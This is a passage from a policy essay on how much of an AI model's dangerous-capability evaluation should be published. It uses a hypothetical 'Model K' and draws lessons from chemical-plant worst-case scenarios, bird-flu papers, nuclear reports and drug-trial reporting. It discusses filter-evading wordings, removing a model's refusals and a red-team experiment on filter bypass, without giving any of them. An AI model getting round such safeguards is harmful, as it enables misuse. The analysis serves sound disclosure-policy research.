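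The public cannot tell whether a secret review was strict, careless or corrupt. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this case. Londoño argues that an evaluation is meant to give people a second opinion on a company's claims, which a secret one can't do. People may suspect favouritism when the government clears a model, and a grudge when it restricts one. Londoño also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had cleared its model. Like De Mooy, Londoño would keep details useful to attackers secret but publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it.

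### What a short public notice could contain

De Mooy's minimum is modest. The government would publish yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and would send Congress an unclassified summary. If it restricted a model, it would promptly tell the public and give the basis for doing so. For Model K, a notice along these lines might read (all details invented):

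> Model K was tested for cyber abilities but not for biology or chemistry. The government had access to it from 3 to 28 March. The outcome was release with conditions. For the first four weeks, only operators of critical infrastructure may use the model. The developer agreed to this under the voluntary framework.

An attacker would learn from the notice that Model K is probably good at hacking, which its developer might well advertise. The notice contains no test question, software flaw or score. Competitors could learn about a launch in advance, but the government could avoid that by publishing the notice only once the model is on sale. A notice for each model would also be more useful than yearly figures, because developers release new models every few weeks or months.

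Biologists would know from the notice that they couldn't rely on the government's review for the risk that worried Model K's developer. Customers would know why they couldn't yet use the model. If one company's reviews regularly took 10 days and a rival's took 30, journalists and members of Congress could ask why. But they couldn't judge whether the cyber tests were any good unless the government also published at least the kinds of ability it tests and the standard of evidence it applies.

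## Does publishing the evidence help attackers?

A public notice that officials have tested a model is almost useless to an attacker. Some of the full file, such as test scores, would also help very little, but a transcript in which the model repairs a failed experiment could serve as instructions.

Publication can cause security harm by helping someone who wants to hurt people or break into systems, and commercial harm by helping a competitor. It can also spoil a test if later models train on its questions.

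Each kind of harm justifies excluding different readers. Almost nobody should see a method for growing a pathogen. Competitors shouldn't see a company's training methods, but that is no reason to hide them from an official, or from a university scientist who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Nobody who trains models should see the test questions, and if an outside evaluator wrote them, that includes the developer. A reader who finds a gap marked only "sensitive" can't tell which reason applies.

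### The file, item by item

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured most of these harms.

| Item | Security harm | Commercial harm | Spoils the test? | Value to outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and thresholds | Low for a model on sale, higher for a secret one | Low | No | High |
| Test questions | High if they describe a hazardous method, otherwise low | Low | Yes | High |
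| Methods of drawing out ability | Low in outline, high for exact recipes | Medium | Slightly | High |
| Dangerous transcripts | High | Low | Partly | High for specialists, low for others |
| Safeguard settings | Low in outline, high for exact settings and successful attacks | Medium | No | Medium |
| Weight security | Low in outline, high for names and systems | Low | No | Medium |
| Training methods | Medium | High | No | Medium |

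The case for publishing scores is strong. Anyone can try a model that is on sale, so an attacker learns little from hearing that Model K scored 53% on laboratory troubleshooting, but a biologist outside the company can learn from the score that the model crossed the developer's own threshold. The main exception is a model that a company uses only internally, because attackers can't try it and would learn from a high score that its weights are worth stealing.

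Readers also need to see some test questions to judge whether a test measures what the developer claims. Model K's developer shouldn't publish its hazardous sample question, but it could publish one in the same format about a harmless organism, or questions it no longer uses. Nobody can withdraw a published method for growing a pathogen, so publishing one is worse than spoiling a test question, which testers can replace with some effort.

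The developer should separate the methods used to draw out the model's abilities by how much they would help an attacker. It can safely publish that Model K did better with search tools and more time to reason, because any competent attacker would try both. Publishing the exact procedure for removing the model's refusals is more dangerous, especially if the procedure also works on models that anyone can download.

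Most readers of the transcripts couldn't tell whether Model K had repaired a failed procedure correctly. Only a few specialists could, so the developer or the holder could consult them privately and still make their verdict public. Transcripts of hacking tests may become much safer to publish once suppliers have fixed the flaws described in the transcripts and customers have installed the fixes.

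The public can also know how often attempts to get round the filter succeed. Publishing the three wordings that beat it, or the exact threshold at which it blocks a request, would help attackers. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer can publish its general rules for protecting the weights, but not the names of the staff who approve copies.

The reasons for not publishing training methods are mainly commercial. Publishing them might also speed up other developers dangerously, as Anthropic argued about its own research, but that wouldn't justify withholding them from officials.

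Publishing the whole file would help attackers, but withholding it all would hide the 53% from independent biologists. Sorting the file into public and confidential material avoids both outcomes, but someone has to do the sorting, and items that are harmless on their own can become dangerous when someone collects and compares them. American officials faced both difficulties in the late 1990s, when they had to decide what to do with chemical plants' accident plans.

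### The chemical plants' worst cases

In 1984 a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with several laws on chemical accidents. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that holds large amounts of very hazardous chemicals must send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the public must have access to the plan. Each plan describes hypothetical accidents, including a worst case in which the plant loses the entire contents of its largest vessel or pipe. For that case, the plant estimates how far the chemical would spread and how many people live within that distance. About 15,000 plants had filed plans by 2000.

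The EPA designed the plan as an electronic form, and many members of its advisory committee wanted to put the plans on the internet. EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) describes how the FBI and the intelligence agencies objected, fearing that anyone in the world could search for a target without leaving a record. The EPA agreed to keep the accident scenarios offline, but officials then realised that a freedom-of-information request might force it to release the whole database electronically. A joint hearing on the subject, the House Committee on Commerce's *Internet Posting of Chemical “Worst Case” Scenarios*, was subtitled "A Roadmap for Terrorists".

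Congress's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted the scenarios from such requests for at least a year. During that time, the government had to assess the risk of posting them and the safety benefits of disclosure, then write rules based on both. An official who wilfully distributed the restricted sections could be fined up to $1 million for a year's violations.

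The law restricted the format of disclosure more than the facts that could be disclosed. Officials could still tell residents what a scenario contained, as long as they didn't copy the restricted sections, open the database to the public or publish a state or national ranking of plants. A plant could publish its own scenarios, and almost every plant had to summarise them at a public meeting or in a notice. The plans' executive summaries stayed public.

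The Justice Department then ranked the items in the scenarios by danger, much as the table above does for an AI model. It ranked highest the distance a chemical would travel, the number of residents within that distance, the nearby schools and hospitals, and any map, because these would let someone compare thousands of plants and choose the deadliest target. It put information on how a release might happen second, such as the chemical, the quantity and the point of failure. It put details of safety equipment last, partly because very similar information was already public in other parts of the plans.

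The order of risk would be rather different for an AI model. An attacker who reads the three wordings that beat Model K's filter can use them immediately, whereas one who reads about the wall around a chemical tank still has to get past it. Scores are the closest equivalent to the casualty estimates, but they matter less because attackers can compare models on sale by trying them. The Justice Department's concern would apply much better to a table ranking every company's unreleased models by how well they help people make weapons.

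### Fifty-five reading rooms

The Department of Justice and EPA's final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), required at least 50 federal reading rooms across the country. Visitors had to show photo identification, sign in, and certify that they hadn't exceeded the limit of 10 plants a month. They could read the scenarios on paper and take notes, but they couldn't copy or remove the pages. Some rooms required an appointment at least three days ahead.

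Officials chose the limit of 10 because 82% of the counties with such plants had 10 or fewer. Visitors could also see the scenarios for plants near their home or workplace, which did not count toward the limit. Officials allowed handwritten notes because copying thousands of scenarios by hand would be slow, and readers would trust the resulting database less than an official one.

The less sensitive items could go online. EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a guide for the public, also explains an address search that let residents check whether a release might reach a home or school. The search didn't name the plant, but it listed agencies that could help residents identify it. This summary was useful because it gave residents the information that mattered most to them and gave an attacker much less than the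 database would.

Hardly anyone uses the rooms. The government set up 55, but EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* counts 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, most of them to the headquarters in Washington. State and local agencies may offer similar access, but none of those the EPA contacted for an earlier review had recorded a visitor. The online service also attracts few people, as the EPA expects about 322 address searches a year. The EPA attributes part of the decline in visits to a Right to Know website that makes travelling to a room largely unnecessary.

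The EPA had good reason to expect this in 2000. Local emergency committees held information on about 560,000 facilities that stored hazardous chemicals, but together they received only about 3,500 requests a year. In contrast, an environmental group's website that ranked and explained pollution data had more than half a million page views a month. Public access on paper therefore amounts to almost no public access. This matters less for AI transcripts, which only specialists could use, than for scores.

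The restrictions also discouraged people whom Congress had meant to inform. According to the EPA and the Department of Justice, many state and local officials were unwilling to obtain the scenarios or discuss them because they feared the penalties, even though the law punished only wilful disclosure. The EPA acknowledges that it also restricted its whole database of plans, although the law covered only the accident scenarios.

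### Rule changes from 2017 to 2026

Most of the later argument has been about the unrestricted part of the plans, such as the names of chemicals and the history of accidents. The EPA has changed its mind several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Plants must give hazard information to any member of the public within 45 days of a request |
| 2019 | The EPA withdraws this duty because it had given too little weight to security |
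| March 2024 | Plants must answer requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles; the EPA puts most of the unrestricted data online |
| April 2025 | The EPA takes the online tool down |
| February 2026 | The EPA proposes to end the plants' duty and restore the tool without its map, searchable only by county or plant name |

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) restored the right to ask. The EPA chose six miles because about 90% of the worst-case toxic releases would stay within that distance. The 2026 proposal would leave the reading rooms unchanged, although it calls them inefficient and misstates their limit as 10 plants a year.

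As of late November 2026, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed the tool as offline. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule by the end of the year. One alternative in the proposal is to remove the tool permanently.

Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, object that the EPA still relies on the Justice Department's assessment from 2000, even though terrorism and the internet have changed since. They also calculate that the 2024 duties to share information cost only $1,112 per plant each year. They argue that people couldn't properly comment on changes to a tool the EPA had already removed, and point out that when a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, exploded in March 2026, its plan was no longer online. The tool had never included the worst-case scenarios, so removing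 it withheld only information that Congress had not restricted, which makes the removal harder to defend than the original restriction.

### Did the secrecy make anyone safer?

The evidence can't show whether publication helps attackers. In its 2026 proposal, EPA says it is "not aware of any new data" linking publication of the sensitive data to crime or deliberate releases. It also cites a 2021 database of attacks on chemical plants, which lists no terrorist attack in North America since the 1970s. But the restricted scenarios never went online as a complete set, so the lack of attacks doesn't show that posting them would have been safe.

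The accident figures have a similar weakness. Chernila and Pacenza quote EPA counts of 147 accidents at 12,396 plants in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 plants in 2023. The rate per plant fell by about 40% while most of the plans were hard to obtain. Safety can evidently improve without publication, but it might have improved faster with it.

The best evidence that publication reduces harm came from a different programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, which publishes how much pollution each factory emits. Reported emissions fell by 43% in roughly the first decade, while industrial production rose by 28%. Industry commenters attributed the fall to economic incentives and other regulations. The Department of Justice and the EPA accepted that these had contributed, but noted that factories the press had named as the worst polluters cut emissions significantly more than others, even among factories with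 fairly low emissions.

The two agencies didn't quantify the risks and benefits of posting the scenarios because they couldn't estimate the probability of an accident or an attack. They restricted the scenarios partly because any harm from posting would begin at once, while the safety benefits would take time. They also expected a deliberate release to be much worse than most accidents. Police had stopped two plots against American chemical plants in the previous two years, so the fear had some basis. But accidents were already causing harm. The plants had reported about 1,900 serious ones over five years, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. The decision to keep the complete set offline was reasonable, but it relied on a judgement about an attack that hadn't happened.

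### Two bird flu papers

The chemical dispute was about facts that would help someone choose a target. In 2011, scientists and officials faced the same problem with a laboratory method, which more closely resembles Model K's hazardous transcripts.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had used ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do, to study how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Their papers described genetic changes that seemed to make this possible. Knowing these changes could help scientists notice when a wild virus was becoming more dangerous, but it might also help someone make such a virus. *Science* and *Nature* were planning to publish the papers.

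In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the methods or other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. A National Academies timeline records that the government agreed and started working on a way to give the full details to people who needed them. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* describes the intended recipients as selected scientists. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers, provided the government created this system.

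Nobody created a system in time for sharing the full papers with selected recipients. Laboratories monitoring bird flu in Asia had an obvious use for the list of mutations, so the recipients couldn't all be American. Someone would have had to choose and check the recipients, hold the full papers, and stop copies from spreading across many countries. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that this wasn't practical in the short term, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

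At the end of March the board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. NIH, the US medical research agency that had funded the work, said the board had considered clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information. The board also strongly supported unrestricted communication as a general principle (NSABB 2012). CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that the government had launched a new policy on such research the day before. The journals published both papers within about three months.

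The reversal shows how hard it is to redact a paper when no one has decided who may read the redacted parts. Without a working system for sharing the methods, redacting them would have kept them from flu laboratories as well as from attackers. The reversal doesn't show that the papers were harmless, since six of the 18 members who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed full publication after reading the new evidence.

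A deposit with the AI Office avoids part of this difficulty, because the law already names one recipient. But it does not help outside scientists who might want to use Model K's elicitation methods to test another model. If a scheme's organizers promise them access, rules for who qualifies and how they will read the file should be in place before the developer removes the methods from the public version.

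### Nuclear safety reports

Nuclear regulators have more experience of publishing safety evidence with the security details removed. Before the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large share of its documents on individual power stations. Afterwards it took its website offline and gradually put documents back as staff screened them. Today the public can read long safety reports on a reactor's design and its behaviour in an accident, but not the detailed plans for guarding it.

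The Commission treats commercial secrets separately. A company that wants to keep parts of a document secret normally supplies a complete version and a public one with those parts removed. It must also explain in a sworn statement why it needs the secrecy. Readers can see where the gaps are, and officials can compare the two versions. An AI developer that had to swear to its reasons would find it harder to hide a result that was merely embarrassing.

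Security rules can conceal a safety problem. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that made fuel for the US Navy. That amount could have started a nuclear chain reaction in the wrong place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been withholding documents about the plant for security reasons since 2004, and the public didn't learn of the leak until 2007. Residents had a strong interest in knowing, and officials could have told them without describing the plant's guards or its fuel. An AI company or regulator could make the same mistake by keeping an entire biology test secret because one question names a pathogen.

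In Britain, a company with a new nuclear reactor design can publish its safety evidence before anyone builds the reactor. Regulators examine the design over several years in a process called the Generic Design Assessment. The company publishes its safety case online, leaving out sensitive security information and commercial secrets, and invites public comments. It has to answer them, and the regulators can read both the comments and the answers. The regulators also publish their own assessments. A member of the public can therefore challenge the argument that a cooling system is reliable without knowing how to sabotage it.

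Safety and security are harder to separate in an AI file than in a nuclear one. A reactor's cooling calculations are mostly about accidents, while Model K's biology test is about deliberate misuse, so the evidence that reassures a reader may also interest an attacker. Nuclear practice is a good guide to explaining the gaps and publishing the main argument, but a weaker guide to how much of a dangerous-capability test is safe to publish.

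### What would settle the question for AI

Researchers can measure some of these harms directly, because they can attack a copy of an AI model without hurting anyone. To find out whether a description of Model K's filter is dangerous, an institute could randomly assign skilled testers to three groups. The first would get only the public summary, the second would also get a general account of how the filter works, and the third would get both of these and the three successful wordings. The testers would then try to get past the filter on Model K and similar filters on other models.

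If the second group succeeded no faster than the first, the developer would have little reason to hide the general account. If the third group did much better even after the developer repaired the filter, that would justify keeping the wordings secret for longer. The institute could test the elicitation methods in the same way, by measuring how much extra ability each group drew out of a model.

It would be easier to measure how badly publication spoils a test. The developer could publish a random half of the test's harmless questions and keep the other half secret. If later models did much better on the published half, the gap would show roughly how much publication had inflated their scores.

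After publishing a system card, a company could also search its own logs for users who copied the card's prompts or attack methods. Finding many successful copies would be good evidence of harm, but finding none would be less informative, because a careful attacker might change the wording or use another company's model.

The benefits of publishing need measuring too. An institute could prepare test files with deliberate mistakes, such as a question format that hides a difference between models, or a score that leaves out a stronger run. It would give some experts the summary, others a redacted file and others the complete one, then count the mistakes each group found. If experts with the redacted file found nearly as many as those with the complete one, there would be little reason to publish the dangerous transcripts.

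None of these experiments would show how many people would try to use a published method for making a weapon, which the chemical agencies couldn't estimate either. A small measured advantage to attackers should be enough reason to keep material that could help one person kill thousands out of public view, but the developer should have to show some real harm before leaving out a score such as Model K's 53%.

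## Do summaries mislead when only the regulator has the data? The record of medicine

For decades, drug companies gave regulators the full results of their clinical trials but published journal articles about only some of the trials. Doctors had to choose treatments based on the articles alone. Researchers have since obtained many of the confidential documents and compared them with what the companies published. Nobody has yet been able to make this comparison for AI on any scale.

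### What the regulator had

The main confidential document is the clinical study report, a company's complete account of one trial. As Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) explain in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, it has the same basic sections as a journal article but runs to hundreds or thousands of pages. It includes the protocol (the plan written before the trial), the statistical analysis plan, and long tables of results. The report draws on case report forms, on which the trial's doctors record what happened to each patient.

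Study reports contain information that journal articles leave out. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, looked for 12 basic items in the documents behind 16 of its assessments. The items included how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and which side effects occurred. The study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, and the journal articles on 46%.

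Hardly anyone outside companies and regulators read these reports. Companies submitted them on the understanding that officials would protect trade secrets. Even after Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintained that the Act did not cover test data on safety and effectiveness. In 2012, Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other independent groups that had based a review of a drug mainly on regulatory documents.

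### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on and say in advance how it will measure the result. After the trial, it submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. The agency's written reviews therefore record what happened in each trial, including those that failed.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared those reviews with journal articles. They collected the reviews for 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They got the older reviews from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests, and the newer ones from the FDA's website. They then searched for an article on each trial, and wrote to the drug company if they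 couldn't find one.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | No publication found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought 94% of them were positive. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive. The articles also exaggerated the drugs' average advantage over a placebo by about a third. The drugs still did better than placebo overall, so the journals misled doctors more about how well the drugs worked than about whether they worked.

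The 11 trials in the fourth column are the closest parallel to Model K. In each trial, the drug failed on the main outcome in the protocol, and the article highlighted a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Turner and colleagues found that nine of the articles left out the planned result. Model K's developer did something similar when it published the 44% and left out the 53%.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gap came from companies not submitting articles and how much from journals rejecting them. An AI developer publishes its own system card, so journal rejection can't explain what the card leaves out. Antidepressants may also be an unusually bad case, since later studies found less bias for drugs that treat schizophrenia and anxiety.

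The FDA had the data, checked them and reached its own view of every trial, so it was not misled. Journal articles still gave doctors a much more favorable picture of the results. This weakens the argument that a developer will write an honest summary because an official has the full file.

### Study 329

A misleading article can hide harm as well as exaggerate benefit. In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents in a trial called Study 329. For eight weeks, 275 patients with major depression took paroxetine, a placebo, or an older drug called imipramine. In a 2001 article, the researchers called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi 2015, *The BMJ*).

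The FDA never approved Paxil for this age group. In October 2002 it wrote to the company that Study 329 and two other trials had failed to show that the drug worked in children with depression. It also agreed that the drug's label did not have to describe them. American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, so they could keep prescribing Paxil to teenagers. They had access to the article but not to the FDA's letter.

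*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial following the original protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference could easily be chance, and it was below the four points that the protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any outcome planned in the protocol. The good results in the 2001 article came from four measures that weren't in the protocol. The company said it had added them to an analysis plan before it knew which patients had taken which drug, but Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for that plan and never received it.

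The number of patients who became suicidal or harmed themselves depends on which account one reads:

| Account | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's confidential study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had classified most of these events as "emotional lability". The 2015 team went back to the doctors' original descriptions and counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drug. They acknowledge that classifying a few cases in other reasonable ways would change the totals.

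The confidential report had its own problems. An official who read only its main tables would have counted seven cases. For 31 of the paroxetine patients, the case report forms recorded 159 side effects and other adverse events of all kinds, while the listings in the company's report contained only 136 for the same people. GSK let the team read the forms only through a remote desktop. There were about 77,000 pages, and the system was so slow that in practice one person did the work. The team managed to check the forms for 93 of the 275 patients and found at least 1,000 pages missing.

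The AI Office could have the same difficulty, since it receives the developer's account of the tests with a few sample transcripts and has to ask for the rest. If Model K's developer had scored some dangerous answers as harmless, the Model Report would contain the same mistake.

GSK denied that the 2001 article was false or misleading. In 2012 it paid $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, without explaining what the concerns were. Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* that a judge has since dismissed a lawsuit seeking a retraction, and that the lawyer who brought it is now suing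 to make the publisher attach a corrective notice. Researchers with access to the data reached a better answer but had no power to correct the original article.

### Tamiflu

Governments relied on published summaries too. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion stockpiling Tamiflu, Roche's antiviral drug. American health officials said it would reduce hospital admissions and save lives. Doshi and colleagues traced most of the claims about hospital admissions and complications to one 2003 article, which combined ten of Roche's trials.

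The FDA knew about the same trials, concluded that Tamiflu was not proven to reduce complications, and made Roche say so on the label. Other American health agencies still made larger claims for the drug, and the FDA never publicly challenged them. The FDA's conclusion appeared publicly as a sentence on the label, without the evidence that might have persuaded another agency.

In 2009 a team from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, questioned the claims. Roche offered the team access to data under a contract that would have required it to keep both the data and the contract secret. Roche also objected that another group was starting a similar analysis. In December it promised to release full study reports on the ten trials "within the coming days", but it provided only parts of them, about 3,200 pages. Over the next year and a half it gave a series of reasons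 for withholding the rest, saying that some of the reviewers lacked independence, that the team already had all the detail it needed, and that assessing detailed data was a job for regulators.

The team then asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, and received tens of thousands of pages. They also learned that the agency did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

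Obtaining the complete reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, took about four years. The resulting review of Tamiflu, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), used 20 trials and found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours but made no difference to their hospital admissions. Fewer of the adults who took it had pneumonia in trials that relied on doctors' unconfirmed reports, but the effect was not statistically significant in the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form. When healthy people took the drug as a precaution, fewer developed symptoms, but the review found no evidence that it stopped them from passing on the virus, an effect some pandemic plans had depended on.

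The harms were clearer than before. One extra person had nausea for every 28 adults treated, and one extra person vomited for every 22. People who took the drug as a precaution also had more psychiatric problems. Cochrane's editor-in-chief told Medical Xpress (2014) that the original publications had not fully reported these harms.

Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* reported that Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate". In 2015 a different team, with indirect funding from Roche, analysed patient-level data and did find fewer hospital admissions among adults with confirmed flu. Access to the data didn't settle the argument, but scientists could now argue about particular trials and methods, whereas in 2009 the Cochrane team couldn't check Roche's claims at all.

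### Registering trials before the results are known

Public registration now lets outsiders see that a trial exists even if the company never publishes it. The US government opened an online registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it beforehand, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. In 2007 Congress required researchers to register many trials and post basic results.

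A registry entry lists the main outcome that the researchers plan to measure, so a reader can notice if the company later publishes a different outcome or nothing.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 study for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and companies published all of those accurately. Of the 15 negative trials, they published seven accurately (47%), left six unpublished, and reported two only in a joint article that emphasised a positive combined result. For the older drugs, companies had published 11% of negative trials accurately, or four of 37. The 2008 paper gives three of 36, so it seems that one trial was reclassified.

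The articles still exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage over placebo, but by about half as much as before. When the team counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared. For the two newest drugs, companies had reported every trial accurately.

Registration probably explains much of the improvement, although Turner and colleagues accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced a similar one. Enforcement doesn't explain it, because the American government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines for missing results but had not.

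### Publishing the reports themselves

Europe went further. In 2010 the EMA announced plans to release study reports once it had decided on a drug. Under Policy 0070, which it adopted in October 2014, it publishes reports on new medicines without waiting for a request. The policy applies to applications from January 2015 onward, including those the agency rejects or the company withdraws. The first reports appeared in October 2016.

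Two years later, in December 2018, the agency suspended publication to protect its main work of assessing medicines. It was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit and was losing staff. It made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and restarted in September 2023, beginning with medicines that contain a new active substance. For nearly five years, the regulator received reports on most new medicines as usual, but the public couldn't read them on its website. A regulator short of money or staff will probably cut publication early, because no application depends on it.

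| | European Medicines Agency | Health Canada | US FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's study reports | Published after the decision, under Policy 0070 | Published after the decision since 2019; older ones on request | Not routinely published |
| Regulator's own account | Assessment report | Summary of the decision | Detailed scientific reviews of approved drugs |
| Records of individual patients | Not published | Not published | Not published |

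The American approach is almost the reverse of the European one. The FDA publishes long reviews by its own scientists but very little of what companies send. In 2018 it asked companies to let it publish parts of their study reports. Only one company took part, with a prostate cancer drug, and the FDA ended the experiment two years later.

The FDA also kept most of its rejection letters secret until it began publishing them in 2025, so the public often knew only what the company chose to announce. In a 2015 paper in *The BMJ*, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases contained about 14% of the statements in the letters. In seven letters the agency had noted a higher death rate among treated patients, but only one company mentioned it.

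This comparison is even closer to the AI case than the antidepressant study, because a company wrote each press release itself while officials held a document that contradicted it or supplied what it left out. Stock-market rules punished false statements to investors, but the companies mostly omitted information, which is much harder to punish.

### Who decides on a redaction

Under Policy 0070, the company marks the passages it wants to remove and sends the agency a table of reasons for those it considers commercially confidential. It has to show that the information isn't already public and that releasing it would damage its legitimate economic interests. Officials check each request against the full text and accept or reject it. A company that still disagrees can go to court before publication, and some companies have also fought the release of files that outsiders requested.

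The agency doesn't generally treat trial results as commercial secrets, so a company can't remove a result because it would hurt sales. In its report on the first year, the agency said it had rejected most of the commercial redactions companies proposed, and that the rest affected about one page in 10,000.

Canada's rules are stricter on paper. By law, the clinical information in the file stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its decision. The two narrow exceptions are material the company didn't use to support its application and test methods only the company uses.

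Privacy redactions are much more common. Companies have to remove or alter details that could identify a patient, such as dates, places and rare conditions. The EMA recommends keeping the chance of identifying any participant at or below 9%. Companies have often removed whole descriptions of individual patients to be safe, even though those descriptions might reveal that "emotional lability" meant a suicide attempt.

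The Californian and New York laws and the EU Code don't provide for anyone to make this kind of comparison for an AI developer's redactions. Policy 0070 shows that a regulator can do it for documents thousands of pages long. It also suggests that companies ask for a lot of secrecy they can't justify when someone reads the request.

### What outsiders did with the data

The best example of an unexpected use began with Paxil. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trials of the drug in children (*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting*). GSK agreed to post its trial results online. Independent researchers then analyzed the posted results for Avandia, GSK's diabetes drug, and found signs that it increased the risk of heart attacks. The EMA suspended Avandia in 2010. The FDA also restricted the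 drug but relaxed the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial, so the size of the danger remains uncertain.

Most readers of the European reports are specialists. A few thousand people used the agency's website in its first year, far more than have used the EPA's reading rooms. Even a small audience can matter, because a single team of readers can change what doctors believe about a drug.

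Regulators have warned that outsiders make mistakes too. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), who worked for European drug agencies, agreed that trial data should not count as commercially confidential. But they pointed out that academics have careers to advance and might search a large dataset until they found something alarming. A false scare could lead patients to refuse a vaccine or stop taking a useful drug. They suggested that researchers submit a full analysis plan before receiving the data. This seems fair, since trial registration requires companies to state their own plans in advance.

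### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A trial of an antidepressant is almost useless to an attacker. The main reason to redact it is to protect the patients, and a company can usually do that while leaving the results intact. In an AI file, the dangerous passage may itself be the evidence, as with the transcripts in which Model K repairs a failed experiment. Publishing nearly the whole report, as Europe does for drugs, would therefore be a mistake for many tests of dangerous abilities. (The confidential part of a drug application is still worth stealing, as hackers showed when they took vaccine documents from the EMA in 2020.)

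But Turner and colleagues needed to know which trials the company had run, what it had planned to measure and what the regulator concluded. They did not need the equivalent of those transcripts. The corresponding facts about Model K are the name of the test, the 50% threshold, the two scores and an official's opinion, and none of them would help anyone make a weapon.

Drug companies, unlike most AI developers, also need the regulator's approval before they can sell a new product. This gives them a strong reason to hand over every trial, and the regulator has to read the trials to make its decision. Yet the FDA's fuller and better-checked files did not stop journals from publishing misleading accounts of drug trials. The AI Office has less leverage over what it receives, so there is little reason to expect its files to do more to prevent misleading summaries.

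An AI model that is on sale is easier to check than a drug. Anyone with a modest budget can test the model, as SecureBio did with o3, while repeating a drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients. A developer that badly misdescribed its public product would probably be caught. But outsiders can't repeat tests on a version without safeguards or on a model that the company uses only internally, so they depend most on the summary for those results.

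Late disclosure is more useful in medicine than in AI. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so a report that appears a year after approval is still useful. Developers replace AI models within months, and a correction that took as long as the Tamiflu review would describe a model that nobody used any more. The useful facts about a model therefore have to come out at release or soon after.

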